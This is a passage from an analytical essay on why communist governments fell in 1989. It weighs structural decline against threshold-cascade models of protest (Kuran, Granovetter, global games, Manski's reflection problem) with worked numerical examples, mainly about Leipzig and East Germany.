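China is his example of a country that did not reach a tipping point in 1989. On 17 May more than a million people marched in Beijing, a crowd comparable to the largest East German demonstration that November. Supporting protests took place in some 400 cities, and a few local party committees openly backed them. The leadership met outside the capital, arrested the dissenters in its own ranks, including some generals, and declared martial law. Crowds stopped the first army convoys, and the troops withdrew to bases outside the city. The government then brought up its most reliable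 units, had some of them watch the others for signs of defection, and retook the city on 3 and 4 June, killing hundreds of people.

This comparison considerably strengthens the structural explanation. China's communist party faced an enormous crowd in the same year as East Germany's, and it survived because it had its own army and its leaders stayed united. But Collins also says the Chinese government won by preventing a bandwagon from forming among its opponents. If so, crowds were dangerous even to a strong state, and the Chinese case shows only that a large crowd is not enough to bring down a government, not that the East German government would have fallen without one.

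Collins accepts that East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Hungary had tipping-point revolutions. He argues that these revolutions, unlike those of 1848, led to lasting change because they were all effects of a deeper breakdown in the Soviet Union, where the cost of the arms race had overburdened the budget. His account places the breakdown in Moscow rather than in Berlin and Prague. This resolves Chirot's difficulty about the working police forces, because a government with plenty of well-paid police can still lose the army it relies on.

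However, the depth of the change afterwards is weaker evidence than it looks. East Germany joined West Germany in October 1990 and adopted its institutions, which would have transformed the country whether its old government had been declining for decades or had fallen because of one bad decision.

### Whether anyone could have predicted it

In May 1995 the *American Journal of Sociology* published a symposium on prediction, with main articles by Kuran, Collins and Charles Tilly and comments from other scholars. Kuran defended his claim that revolutions will continue to surprise us. Collins in effect cited his own record in reply, and argued that prediction is possible with the right theory and accurate data. Tilly disagreed with how both men framed the question. He did not think revolutions follow a general law that could be used to predict the next one, and he wanted sociologists to look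 for smaller causal mechanisms that combine differently in each case.

Kuran and Collins contradict each other less than this suggests. Someone who believed Collins in 1980 would have expected the Soviet empire to be in serious trouble by about 2020, and would still have been astonished by the events in Prague in November 1989. Kuran's claim is about that kind of surprise. A series of mostly correct forecasts that named the country and approximate year would count heavily against his claim, but one forecast with a margin of several decades does not.

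Collins's claim needs a longer record too. Many large states get into trouble over fifty years, so it would help to know how often his principles have predicted a collapse that never came. The historian Paul Kennedy used similar reasoning about overextension in 1987, and Welsh reads him as expecting the decline of the United States. Welsh argues that the Soviet Union collapsed instead because it was under even more strain and had fewer resources. That is reasonable, but he already knew the outcome when he wrote it.

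Some scholars blame the failure of experts on international relations to foresee a peaceful Soviet collapse more on the facts available at the time than on the theories. International Affairs at LSE's *Understanding the End of the Cold War* attributes this view to Michael Cox, who studied that failure. Better information might have helped experts assess budgets and army morale, but it would have helped less in predicting the Soviet decision not to intervene, which by Kramer's account came only in the spring of 1989.

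### Decay, breakdown and stability

Kalyvas distinguishes between a regime's decay and its breakdown, and the structural evidence is much better for decay. Obstructive managers, an overstretched protector and the failure of every kind of reform can explain why communist governments had grown weak by the 1980s. But most of these problems already existed in the 1970s, and the governments lasted another decade or more. The exception is the withdrawal of Soviet protection, which happened late enough to help explain the breakdown as well. Even so, it narrows the timing only to a period of months or years, and cannot explain why the East German government gave way in October rather than the following spring.

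Beissinger suggests a more modest structural claim, that conditions make a revolution more or less likely without guaranteeing it or ruling it out. This seems right, but it makes the theory harder to test on 1989. We can only check a probability against many independent cases, and the six countries were far from independent because they lost the same protector in the same year.

In 2001 the sociologist Jack Goldstone proposed that scholars stop searching for a complete list of causes and explain stability instead, by asking what keeps a government in place and watching for those supports to weaken. For East Germany the supports would include Soviet troops, a disciplined party and police force, a border that kept people in, and a general belief that protest was hopeless. By the start of October 1989 the regime could no longer count on Soviet troops and Hungary had opened a way out, but the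 party and the police were still obeying orders. The loss of the belief that protest was hopeless is hard to classify as structural, because years of decline might have weakened that belief, but so might the sight of 70,000 people walking unharmed through Leipzig.

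## The combined explanation: structural change lowers thresholds and a cascade sets the date

Years of decline can persuade people that protest is worth the risk, and so can one march that ends without shooting. In the combined explanation, the decline prepares a collapse and a cascade determines when it happens. Kuran's 1989 paper already contains this idea, with more qualifications.

### What can prepare a revolution and what can start one

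In Kuran's model, three things can change: what people privately want, what they gain or lose by admitting it, and how many opponents of the government they expect to see. An economic downturn or television showing how other countries are governed can change what people want. This helps prepare a revolution, but Kuran quotes a Russian revolutionary journal's claim that "No village has ever revolted merely because it was hungry." In the model, a change in what people want cannot start a revolution because the newly discontented also wait to see others oppose the government.

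This result depends on how much people value honesty. Kuran allows for exceptional people who get immense satisfaction from speaking the truth, and a country with enough of them could have a revolution simply because they came to hate the government. In the simplest version of the model, a person's threshold is 1 − x, so anyone who agrees completely with the opposition (x = 1) has a threshold of zero and will act alone. Whether discontent can start a revolution by itself therefore depends on how many people like Havel a country has, which we can't work out from the model.

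A change in rewards and penalties can both prepare a revolution and start one. If foreign donors fund the opposition, or the police become less willing to arrest people, the tipping point falls and a smaller push will succeed. If opposing the government becomes safe enough, the quiet state stops being an equilibrium and opposition grows without any push. Kuran thinks eased repression did much to set off the revolutions in France and Iran. The Shah, hoping to forestall pressure from US President Jimmy Carter over human rights, gave the press more freedom and allowed open trials for civilians in military tribunals. Those measures were popular, which is hard to reconcile with theories that trace revolutions to unpopular policies. Tocqueville had already observed that a bad government is usually in most danger when it starts to reform.

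Leniency does not always bring a government down. In one of Kuran's cases, opposing the government suddenly becomes much less risky in a fairly contented society. Public opposition rises from nothing to 5 percent and stops there, because too few people want change strongly enough to bring in the rest.

The number of opponents people expect to see can jump overnight after a rumour or a large march. Such a jump starts a revolution only where structural changes have already made one possible.

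Kuran measures revolutionary potential as the possible jump in opposition minus the push needed to start it. This measure rises as these preparations add up, but it is a poor guide to how near a collapse is. In Kuran's example, a society that needed a push of 50 points to reach 80 percent opposition scored 0.3. A society that needed a push of only 30 points to reach 60 percent would score the same, though a collapse there would be much easier to set off.

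### A worked example

Kuran chose the shapes of his curves to make his points. An ordinary bell curve produces the same behaviour, and its numbers are easy to check. Suppose thresholds in a country follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation 0.2, so that about two-thirds of people have thresholds within 20 points of the average. Under Granovetter's rule, participation settles where the share of people willing to join equals the share already acting:

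r = Φ((r − μ)/0.2)

Here r is the share of the population acting in public, and Φ(z) is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With μ = 0.45, the equation holds at r = 0.015, because the bracket comes to −2.175 and about 1.5 percent of the curve lies below that point. It also holds near r = 0.40, which is the tipping point, and just below r = 1, where nearly everyone is acting.

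Now let some structural change lower the average threshold.

| Average threshold | Acting in public | Tipping point | Push needed | Revolutionary potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 1.5% | 39.9% | 38.4 points | 0.61 |
| 0.40 | 3.3% | 28.8% | 25.5 points | 0.73 |
| 0.36 | 8.3% | 16.6% | 8.3 points | 0.91 |
| 0.35 | rises to 99.9% | none | none | revolution under way |

The quiet state disappears when the average threshold falls to about 0.355, at which point about 12 percent of people are acting. Below that average, participation keeps rising until almost everyone has joined.

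If the average threshold falls by one point a year, an observer who counts protesters sees 1.5 percent of the population at the start, 3.3 percent after five years and 8.3 percent after nine. At that point she would probably report a growing but still small opposition and might forecast 10 percent for the following year, when in fact almost everybody comes out. Over the same nine years the push needed to cause a collapse has shrunk from 38 points to 8, but she could not have seen this by counting protesters.

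She could not have recognized the danger from the 8 percent either, because a country with an average threshold of 0.78 and a standard deviation of 0.5 also settles at about 8 percent and has no tipping point. If protests there doubled for a month, they would then shrink back. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026), a review of sudden changes across several disciplines, describes a similar problem with new technologies, whose adoption can look stable at a low level until enough people use them for adoption to spread rapidly.

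Even once the collapse has begun, participation grows slowly at first. Suppose the average threshold has just fallen from 0.36 to 0.35, and in each round people react to the size of the crowd in the previous one. Participation takes fourteen rounds to climb from 8 to 18 percent, and then only seven more to pass 95 percent. If the rounds were weekly demonstrations, the government would see three months of fairly modest growth before the crowds became overwhelming.

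We can also work out how far a trigger could move the date. If an incident brought an extra 10 percent of the population into the street after five years of decline, the protest would die away. An incident of that size would bring down the government only in the last nine months or so before it would have fallen anyway. An incident that brought out an extra 25 percent could bring the collapse forward by more than four years. If the average threshold fell by one point a decade instead of one a year, even the 10 percent incident could bring the collapse forward by about seven years. The claim that a cascade sets the date may therefore be almost trivial or very important, depending on the size of the incident and how quickly conditions are changing.

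Reversing the structural change would not undo the collapse. Once almost everyone is in the street, people with middling thresholds see enough others protesting to stay, and the average threshold would have to rise to about 0.645 before the crowds went home on their own. This dependence on the past is called hysteresis. Wiedermann, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping*, found it in a version of the model where people respond to their own acquaintances rather than to the whole country. In their calculations, participation jumped suddenly only when roughly half the population or more was open to acting, and grew smoothly otherwise.

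### When the government's strength decides the outcome

In the models discussed so far, people respond to crowds they have already seen. In global games, which economists have studied since work by Carlsson and van Damme in 1993, everyone chooses at once and has to guess what the others will do. These models pose a serious problem for the idea that cascades determine anything.

*Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) sets out a simple version. A government's strength, θ, is the share of the population that must protest to bring it down. A protester loses c, a number between 0 and 1, whatever the outcome, and gains 1 if the government falls. Her payoff is therefore 1 − c if enough others join and −c if they do not, while staying at home gives her 0. Protesting is worthwhile if the chance of success is at least c.

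If everyone knows θ exactly and it lies between 0 and 1, two outcomes are possible: everyone protests and the government falls, or nobody protests and it survives. In either case, nobody could have done better by acting differently alone. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) traces this kind of ambiguity to two simplifying assumptions, that everyone knows the underlying facts and is certain how everyone else will behave.

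Now suppose each person has only her own slightly inaccurate impression of the government's strength, with bell-shaped errors of standard deviation σ, and nothing else to go on. People who think the government weak will protest, so there is some impression x̂ below which they come out. Let θ̂ be the strength of the strongest government that falls. Against that government, the crowd is exactly as large as it needs to be:

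θ̂ = Φ((x̂ − θ̂)/σ)

Next, take the person whose impression is exactly x̂. She expects the government to fall if its true strength is θ̂ or less, and gives this a probability of Φ((θ̂ − x̂)/σ). Because a bell curve is symmetric, that equals 1 − Φ((x̂ − θ̂)/σ), which by the first equation is 1 − θ̂. She is exactly undecided between protesting and staying at home, so her chance of success must equal the cost of protesting:

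1 − θ̂ = c, and therefore θ̂ = 1 − c

Morris and Shin reach the same answer more simply. The undecided person does not know how her impression ranks among everyone else's, so she considers every turnout from 0 to 100 percent equally likely. The chance that turnout reaches θ̂ is therefore 1 − θ̂.

If the cost of protesting, c, is 0.3, every government whose strength, θ, is below 0.7 falls and every stronger one survives. When people's impressions of that strength are very accurate, nearly everyone protests against a government of strength 0.69 and hardly anyone against one of 0.71. A historian would see a sudden mass uprising and could truthfully report that people took part because they expected others to. But anyone who knew θ and c could have predicted the uprising. So evidence that people in Leipzig based their decisions on what they expected others to do would not show that the outcome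 could have gone either way.

The argument requires people's information to be mostly private. If they also share common beliefs about the government's strength, their private impressions have to be accurate enough to outweigh those beliefs. For example, if the common beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.2, the errors in private impressions must have a standard deviation of at most about 0.1. Otherwise there may again be several possible outcomes. Public news makes this condition harder to meet, because everyone who hears it knows that others have heard it too. Horn's television announcement in September 1989 was news of this kind, so the simple model probably suits the years of private grumbling better than that autumn.

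In a model by Angeletos and colleagues, people can also protest more than once and learn from what happens each time. When a government survives an uprising, everyone learns that it was not so weak, and a period may follow in which no new uprising can occur. As people get new information, another uprising becomes possible, though it need not happen. The government's strength may then determine whether it eventually falls, but not when it falls or how many uprisings it survives first. This is close to the combined explanation. East Germany had a failed uprising in 1953 and then went thirty-six years without another, though Soviet tanks are enough to explain that without the model.

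But if a visible shock weakens the government badly enough, an attack becomes inevitable. In an earlier model by Morris and Shin, the government's strength changes at random, and everyone observes it at the end of each period. That strength determines both the outcome and the date.

### Accidents in large populations

Granovetter's example of two nearly identical crowds, only one of which riots, makes chance look decisive. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, asked how much that result depends on people following their thresholds exactly. They simulated groups of 100 with thresholds averaging 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2, where Granovetter had found the outcome most sensitive to chance. When people followed their thresholds exactly, about a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation, and the cascades in the rest failed.

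Macy and Evtushenko then let people make mistakes, on average about 3 percent of the time and mostly when the crowd was close to the size at which they would join. Participation now reached essentially 100 percent within about 25 rounds. If nobody in a group had the threshold needed to continue the cascade, someone with a slightly higher one might join too early and keep it going. The average interest in protesting therefore predicted the outcome better, and the chance makeup of each group mattered less.

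This worked better in larger groups. Groups of 1,000 needed only about 10 rounds, while groups of 10 stayed unpredictable. *Exact Scaling Theory of Social Tipping Phenomena in Finite Populations* (2026) gives a related result for people who follow their thresholds exactly. Near a tipping point of the kind in the worked example, the range of conditions in which chance decides the outcome shrinks with the square root of the population, so it is a hundred times narrower for a million people than for a hundred. Random differences in who has which threshold should therefore matter very little in a whole country, but they could matter a great deal in a small group with unusual power, such as a party's leadership or the officers commanding one city's police.

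Randomness can also make outcomes harder to predict. When interest is weaker and very few people would go first, people who follow their thresholds exactly reliably fail to start a large cascade. *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population* (2026) shows that a lone instigator cannot start one where low thresholds are too rare. But Macy and Evtushenko found that people who are slightly unreliable in following their thresholds sometimes can. They suggest that this may explain surprises such as the Arab Spring and the Soviet collapse, though their evidence comes from simulations, not from either event. Their simulated people also make mistakes independently of one another, and mistakes caused by a rumour that misled half a city at once would not average out in the same way.

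### Structural events with dates of their own

Some structural causes happen at a particular time, although the combined explanation usually treats them as slow. In early 1917 the regiments that normally protected the Tsar in Petrograd were at the front. Most of their replacements were new recruits with less training and more sympathy for the city's residents, and these units fell apart when they met the crowds. Kuran calls this deployment a major strategic error. It weakened the state's ability to use force, the kind of change a structural theorist looks for, only months before the revolution.

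The loss of Soviet backing is the obvious example from 1989 of a structural change that lowered thresholds. Moscow made little effort to save its allies, which *Empire Falls*, a review in The Nation, describes as confusing. It would be a strange coincidence if six unrelated cascades had all been ready in the year Moscow stopped protecting these governments, though they may have been related, since people in each country could see what was happening in the others.

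The decision not to send troops was secret, so people had to infer it from the Soviet Union's failure to intervene when Solidarity won its election in June, when Mazowiecki took office in August, and when Hungary opened its border in September. Each event suggested that protest had become less dangerous, and also showed people getting away with defying or abandoning communist rule. So the lapse of Soviet backing probably determined the year of the collapses, but people learned of it through the same events that a cascade theorist would count as triggers.

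### When the division of labour holds

Wiedermann and colleagues assume that three processes run at different speeds. The number of acquaintances who must join before a person will join changes over years or decades, people's commitment to a cause changes over months or years, and decisions to join happen over days or months. The combined explanation works best when these speeds are far apart. The government's supports weaken slowly, and the public stays quiet for years while the tipping point comes closer. Structural change then raises the odds of a revolution, as Beissinger suggests, and an incident of the right size determines when it happens.

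A sudden structural event that everyone knows about is an exception to this explanation, because the event itself may set the date while the cascade only spreads the news. The explanation also fails once the quiet state no longer exists. In the worked example, the government falls without any incident when the average threshold is 0.35, and observers will probably credit whichever protest was under way at the time.

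If people's thresholds vary very widely, there may be no tipping point. The government then loses support gradually and has time to bargain. The negotiated ends to communist rule in Poland and Hungary look more like this gradual loss than like a cascade, but a party that saw a cascade coming might have bargained too.

### Why the causes have no percentage shares

If both processes mattered, there may be no single answer to how much each contributed, as the worked example shows. In that example, structural change lowers the average threshold from 0.45 to 0.36, and an incident brings out an extra 10 percent of the population. With neither, 1.5 percent of people are acting. The structural change alone raises this to 8.3 percent. The incident alone raises participation for a while, but it falls back to 1.5 percent. With both, participation ends at 99.9 percent.

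If we add the structural change first, it raises participation by 6.8 points and the incident then adds 91.6, so structure gets about 7 percent of the credit. If we add the incident first, it has no lasting effect and structure gets all the credit. Averaging the two orders gives structure a little over half, but other rules for sharing credit could also be reasonable. Most of the rise happens only when both causes are present, so it can't be assigned to either one alone.

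Statistical comparisons between countries do not solve the problem. All six East European governments lost Soviet protection in the same year, so this loss cannot explain why one fell before another, even if none of them would have fallen without it. If we add China to the comparison, the loss may explain a great deal, even though nothing about East Germany has changed. Its measured importance therefore depends on which countries we compare.

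Northcott (2008), in *Weighted explanations in history*, argues that historians' rankings of causes are partly objective and partly subjective. He also argues that several causes can each be responsible for most of an effect, and that an underlying cause need not be more important than an immediate one. Both points fit the example, where removing either the structural change or the incident prevents nearly all of the rise.

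Philosophers disagree about whether causes contribute in degrees. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute to Its Writing?*, discuss the view that it makes sense to ask whether nationalism was more of a cause of the First World War than militarism was. Evaluators of public programmes have a similar problem when several influences produce a result together. Mayne (2019), in *Assessing the Relative Importance of Causal Factors*, thinks there is probably no quantitative answer.

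It is more useful to ask what would have happened if one cause had been missing. In the example, the same incident fails to start a cascade when the average threshold is 0.45 but starts one when it is 0.36. To answer this question for Leipzig, we would need to know how far people's thresholds had fallen before the marches began, and we cannot work that out from the size of the crowds.

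## Why the record of a collapse fits both explanations

Historians often know roughly how many people took part in an uprising and when. Turnout tends to rise slowly, then quickly, then level off, which gives an S-shaped curve. A population in which no one follows anyone else can produce exactly the same curve, so the sudden rise does not prove that people were following one another.

### Two causes of one curve

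Suppose first that people copy. Those who have not yet joined keep meeting others at random, and they join at a rate β times the share p who are already protesting. The share then grows at the rate

dp/dt = βp(1 − p)

because growth requires both people to copy (p) and people who have not yet joined (1 − p). The solution is the logistic curve, where T is the date by which half the population has joined:

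p(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−β(t − T)))

Now suppose people ignore one another completely. Conditions worsen steadily, so that hardship at time t is kt, and each person starts protesting when hardship reaches his or her own breaking point. The breaking points have a logistic distribution, which looks much like an ordinary bell curve, with average m and spread s. The share of people protesting is then

p(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−(kt − m)/s))

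The two formulas are identical when β = k/s and T = m/k. For example, suppose hardship rises by 2 points a week (k), the average breaking point is 12 (m) and the spread is 2 (s). About 2 percent of people are protesting after two weeks, 12 percent after four, 50 percent after six, 88 percent after eight and 98 percent after ten. Three-quarters of the population joins between weeks four and eight, even though hardship rises at a constant rate. If people instead copy one another at a rate of 1 per week (β), starting with a quarter of one percent protesting, the figures are the same on every day.

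Copying at a constant rate is not quite a threshold cascade, but thresholds can produce the curve too. Young (2006), in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, studies a version of Granovetter's model in which people take some time to act after their thresholds have been reached:

dp/dt = λ[F(p) − p]

F(p) is the share of people with thresholds of p or lower, and λ is how quickly people act. If F(p) = 2p − p², so that half of people have thresholds below about 29 percent, the right-hand side becomes λp(1 − p). Once a few people have started, p again follows the logistic curve.

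Young hoped that finer details of the curve might reveal what produced it. If people join simply by meeting someone who has joined, growth cannot speed up after half the population has joined, however much people differ in how readily they copy. Growth in a threshold cascade can. A detailed enough record could therefore rule out simple copying, but not the structural explanation, because Young also shows that some combination of worsening conditions and breaking points will produce any rising curve. In a later version of the paper, Young says that studying the curve's acceleration is "not an identification strategy" and no substitute for good data on individuals.

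Companies have the same problem with sales of new products. If buyers copy one another, a low launch price can pay off because early sales lead to more. If buyers differ only in what they can afford, the company should start with a high price and lower it. Van den Bulte and Stremersch (2003), in *Contagion and heterogeneity in new product diffusion*, point out that researchers can derive the standard sales equation from either assumption, so no single sales curve can show which is right.

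A map of how a collapse spread can't separate the two explanations either. Hybrid corn, a higher-yielding kind of maize, spread outwards from eastern Iowa across the United States, as it would have if farmers were copying their neighbours. Kandler and Steele (2009), in *Innovation Diffusion in Time and Space*, describe two other explanations. The seed cost almost ten times as much as home-grown seed, so it may have become worth buying later for farms with lower yields. The economist Zvi Griliches thought that seed companies went first to regions with large farms and a lot of corn. Similarly, if protests spread outwards from Leipzig, people in nearby towns may have been copying the protesters there, or their towns may have had similar factories and complaints.

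Kandler and Steele make more progress with black-and-white television in the United States, because they have separate data on incomes and prices. A model without copying, in which families bought a set as soon as they could afford one, gave roughly the right timescale. Adding some copying improved the fit by delaying richer families' first purchases. For 1989, the equivalent would be a measurement of people's breaking points that did not come from the turnout figures.

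### The reflection problem

Comparing towns instead of following one crowd over time usually fails to show whether people influenced one another. If people in towns with high turnout were more likely to march than similar people elsewhere, influence is one possible reason. The economist Charles Manski explains the problem in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1991), a working paper he published in revised form in 1993.

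People in the same group may act alike for three reasons. In an *endogenous effect*, a woman is more likely to march because others in her town are marching. Only this kind of effect can produce a cascade. In a *contextual effect*, she responds to what kind of people her neighbours are, whether or not they march; she may be bolder, for example, in a town where many families have relatives who have left for the West. In a *correlated effect*, she and her neighbours act alike because similar people settled in the same place or because they face the same circumstances, such as a lenient police chief or a shock to the whole town.

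A simple equation contains all three:

y = a + bY + cX + dx + e

Here y is the chance that a particular person marches, and x is 1 if she has a relative who has left and 0 otherwise. Y is her town's turnout, and X is the share of the town with such relatives. The endogenous effect is b, the contextual effect is c, and the correlated effect is e, which stands for anything else that affects the whole town.

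Suppose for the moment that e is zero. If we average the equation over everyone in the town, y becomes Y and x becomes X:

Y = a + bY + (c + d)X, and therefore Y = [a + (c + d)X]/(1 − b)

The town's turnout depends only on its composition, so it contains no separate information. Putting this result back into the first equation gives

y = a/(1 − b) + [(c + bd)/(1 − b)]X + dx

A perfect survey of every town would give us three numbers: the constant, the number that multiplies X, and d. But there are four unknowns, a, b, c and d, so many values of b fit equally well.

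Suppose the survey gives a constant of 0.04, a multiplier of 0.4 on X, and d = 0.2. These results fit a country where people respond strongly to turnout (b = 0.5, c = 0.1, a = 0.02) and also one where they ignore it (b = 0, c = 0.4, a = 0.04). In both countries, a town where 30 percent of people have relatives in the West has a turnout of 22 percent. The difference appears only if something interferes with turnout. If a roadblock directly cuts turnout by 5 points, turnout eventually falls by 10 points in the first country, because other people stay at home in response, and by 5 in the second.

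The problem gets worse if e is not zero, because we could then attribute any difference in turnout between towns to unobserved local conditions. With only town averages, we could not even separate c from d.

Manski shows in his working paper that the difficulty can remain even without contextual or correlated effects. Researchers also need to know whose behaviour people are responding to, and they cannot learn this from behaviour alone. A student in Leipzig might have been watching her classmates, her congregation, the whole city or the news from Poland. Manski thinks economists and sociologists have been able to keep very different views about social influence because the available data on behaviour cannot easily settle the question.

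He calls this the reflection problem. In a 2006 lecture, *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, he compares it to watching a person and their mirror image move at almost the same moment. An observer who knew nothing about optics could watch forever without learning whether the person was moving the image, the image was moving the person, or something else was moving both.

Blume, Brock and colleagues are more optimistic. *Linear Social Interactions Models* (2013) shows that researchers can usually recover the effects if they have data on individuals and know who is connected to whom. Suppose Anna knows Bernd and Bernd knows Clara, but Anna and Clara have never met. If Clara's circumstances affect whether Anna marches, the influence presumably passed through Bernd's behaviour. Variation in group averages can also help, because turnout differs more between towns when people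 copy each other than when they decide independently. But local shocks also increase these differences, so researchers have to make assumptions about those shocks.

*Distinguishing mechanisms of social contagion from local network view* (2024) uses data on people's contacts to try to classify individual decisions as prompted by a single contact, made once enough contacts had acted, or made spontaneously. One of its two methods may be unreliable if people's behaviour does not match the assumed process. In any case, historians have no such data for the Leipzig crowds.

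### Repeated events

If a town that has held three demonstrations is more likely than its neighbours to hold a fourth, the reason may be that protest encourages more protest, or that conditions in the town made protest more likely from the start. Statisticians studying factory accidents met this problem long before 1989.

*An Inquiry into the Nature of Frequency Distributions Representative of Multiple Happenings* (Greenwood and Yule, 1920) examined records from one shop of a factory making high-explosive shells, where 584 workers had 253 accidents. If accidents had happened at random, about 379 workers should have had none, 163 one and 36 two. The actual numbers were 397, 133 and 47, so accidents were concentrated among fewer people than chance would predict. Greenwood and Yule thought that having one accident might change a worker's risk of another, or that some workers might have been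 at higher risk from the start. They expected that both would usually be true.

The mathematician William Feller discussed these distributions in *On a general class of "contagious" distributions* (1943), and returned to them in *On the Theory of Stochastic Processes, with Particular Reference to Applications*. The second paper shows that the two explanations can predict exactly the same numbers of people with no accidents, one accident, two accidents and so on. In the contagious version, everyone starts with the same risk. After a time t, someone who has had n accidents has a risk of

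(1 + nd)/(1 + dt)

where d measures how strongly each accident raises the risk of another. In the other version, each person's risk never changes, but risks differ between people according to a particular curve, the gamma distribution.

If d = 1 and t = 1, the contagious formula gives a worker with no accidents a risk of 0.5 and a worker with three accidents a risk of 2. In the second version, an observer has to estimate each worker's true risk from their record. The best estimates are also 0.5 and 2, because people with three accidents are more likely to have been accident-prone all along. Recording the date of every accident would not help distinguish the two versions, since the predicted risk is the same in both at every moment.

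Feller gives football as another example. Goals are bunched into some games more than they would be by chance, perhaps because scoring makes a team more likely to score again, or because some teams are better. He concluded that none of the distributions then in use could show that a process was contagious. A list of East German towns and the number of protests in each would have the same limitation.

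### What makes 1989 harder

These problems would arise even with good data, and the 1989 data are flawed because people hid their opinions. Researchers have to infer thresholds or breaking points from the turnout itself, which brings back the circularity that Granovetter acknowledged. The sociologist Norman Braun's fit of a threshold model to the Leipzig figures is therefore weak evidence.

East Germany also collapsed only once. Seven Monday demonstrations took place from 25 September to the opening of the Berlin Wall, and seven turnout figures are too few to separate the effects of even a handful of possible influences.

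Those influences also arrived together. Honecker lost his post on Wednesday 18 October, between two Monday marches. Someone who marched for the first time on the 23rd might have been encouraged by the previous week's crowd or by the news that Honecker had gone. The crowds probably helped to remove him as well, so treating his removal as an outside shock would credit structural causes with part of the protests' effect. But his rivals in the party may have been ready to remove him anyway, in which case counting his removal as part of the cascade would give the crowds too much credit.

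Finally, scholars study these governments because they fell. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) shows how misleading this selection can be. The title refers to a mistake made in a California trial. An expert witness calculated that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description, and the prosecution treated this as the chance that the defendant was innocent. But in a city of millions, several innocent people might match. The state's Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1968.

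Boettiger and Hastings simulated animal populations that die out if they fall below a critical size. They kept conditions constant, but 266 of 1,000 populations died out by chance. Before dying out, these populations were more likely than the populations as a whole to show two supposed warning signs of a worsening environment: their numbers fluctuated more widely, and each count was more like the one before it. This happened because, under constant conditions, a population can fall below the critical size only through a run of chance declines, which looks like a trend.

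A stable government that fell through bad luck might leave a similar record of a few bad months, growing unrest and then the fall. A historian who looked only at fallen governments could easily mistake those months for long-term decline. Cascade theorists face the same risk if they look only at mass uprisings. Nearly every mass uprising began with a smaller protest, but many other small protests have been forgotten because the crowd went home.

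Suppose nine out of ten governments that collapsed had heavy debts and slow growth beforehand, but so did four out of ten that survived. If one government in twenty collapses in a given period, only about 11 percent of those with heavy debts and slow growth will collapse. A historian who started with the collapses would see the nine out of ten and might think that heavy debts and slow growth were an excellent predictor of collapse.

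*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) avoids this mistake by testing whether a warning sign distinguishes bee colonies that later collapse from those that survive. As the title indicates, hive temperature does not give a usable warning. Boettiger and Hastings found that one method, fitting a specific model of a worsening environment, raised no false alarms in their 266 collapses. They caution that it may still have the same bias, and that repeated experiments are the only sure protection.

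### Similar towns that settle at different levels

The reflection problem depends partly on the equation being a straight line. The economists William Brock and Steven Durlauf studied what changes when people make a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to march. The chance of marching can't fall below 0 or rise above 1, so the effect of turnout must flatten at both ends. Turnout is then no longer a straight-line function of the town's composition, so researchers can in principle separate the influence of other people's behaviour from that of their characteristics. But a researcher who assumes the wrong shape for the curve may find an influence that isn't there.

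A more useful consequence is that similar towns can settle at very different levels. Suppose turnout in every town has to satisfy

Y = 1/(1 + e^(3 − 6Y))

This holds when Y is about 7, 50 or 93 percent. The middle value is a tipping point, as in the threshold models, so towns end up at one of the other two. Two towns with identical people and conditions could have turnouts of 7 and 93 percent because one happened to have a larger first march. If people did not influence one another, the two towns would have the same turnout.

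An opponent can always reply that the towns differed in some way nobody recorded. Brock and Durlauf's later work allows for hidden differences and still reaches partial conclusions if researchers can limit what those differences might be. For example, if towns with more visible grievances do not tend to have fewer hidden ones, they should have higher turnout on average. If their turnout is lower, influence may have kept some of them at the low level while other towns happened to move to the high one.

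This would be hard to apply to 1989, because turnout was still changing every week. It also answers only part of the question, because in Morris and Shin's model people act on what they expect others to do even when the government's strength has already determined the outcome.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Four kinds of evidence could do more than turnout figures can.

Opinion surveys from before the protests would show whether private views had already changed. If people had hated the government just as much in 1985 as in September 1989, a growing desire for change could not explain the timing. Something else must have changed, such as their fear of punishment or their estimate of how many others agreed. If private support had been falling for years, the structural and combined explanations would be more plausible. The surveys would need to repeat the same questions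 each year and give respondents good reason to believe their answers were anonymous. Ideally they would also measure how many others respondents expected to protest.

Accidental differences in who learned of a protest would help separate influence from common causes. Suppose a hill blocks a radio signal, so that one village hears about a march in the next city and an otherwise similar village does not. This is a *natural experiment*, in which chance or geography, rather than an experimenter, determines who is exposed. If protest then grows faster in the village with the signal, news of the march is a likely reason. But the same broadcasts may also have reported that the government was losing its foreign support, and then we could not tell which piece of news mattered. The hill must also not affect protest in any other way, such as by keeping the police out.

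Researchers could also select governments by their earlier conditions, whether or not they later collapsed, and compare what happened to them. If governments with the same weaknesses usually survived unless a protest happened to grow large, triggers and cascades would matter a great deal. If nearly all of them fell within a few years, with or without large protests, the structural explanation would look much better. Van den Bulte and Stremersch made a similar comparison of consumer products in 28 countries. Sales curves were more strongly S-shaped where incomes were more unequal, as they should be if people buy when they can afford to. They were also more strongly S-shaped for products with competing technical standards, where buyers have good reason to wait for others to choose. No single curve could have shown either pattern, and together they suggest that both processes were at work. Finding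 28 governments that are similar enough to compare and did not influence one another is much harder.

In an experiment, researchers could tell some randomly chosen people that many others plan to attend a protest and tell the rest nothing. The two groups should have the same grievances and face the same police on average, so any difference in attendance comes from the message. The researchers could test for thresholds by varying the number they report and checking whether attendance jumps once that number is high enough. They would have to report true numbers, and they could be putting people in danger. A small effect on one march would also not show whether the same influence could push a whole country past its tipping point.

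## Whether private opinion in East Germany had changed before the protests

If structural change lowered East Germans' thresholds, their private opinions should show some sign of it before the autumn of 1989. Several organisations surveyed East Germans in those years, mostly in secret. Their surveys show that young people's attachment to the state collapsed between 1986 and 1988, about a year before the Leipzig marches. It is less certain that older people changed their minds so early, and none of the surveys measured thresholds.

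### The youth institute's surveys

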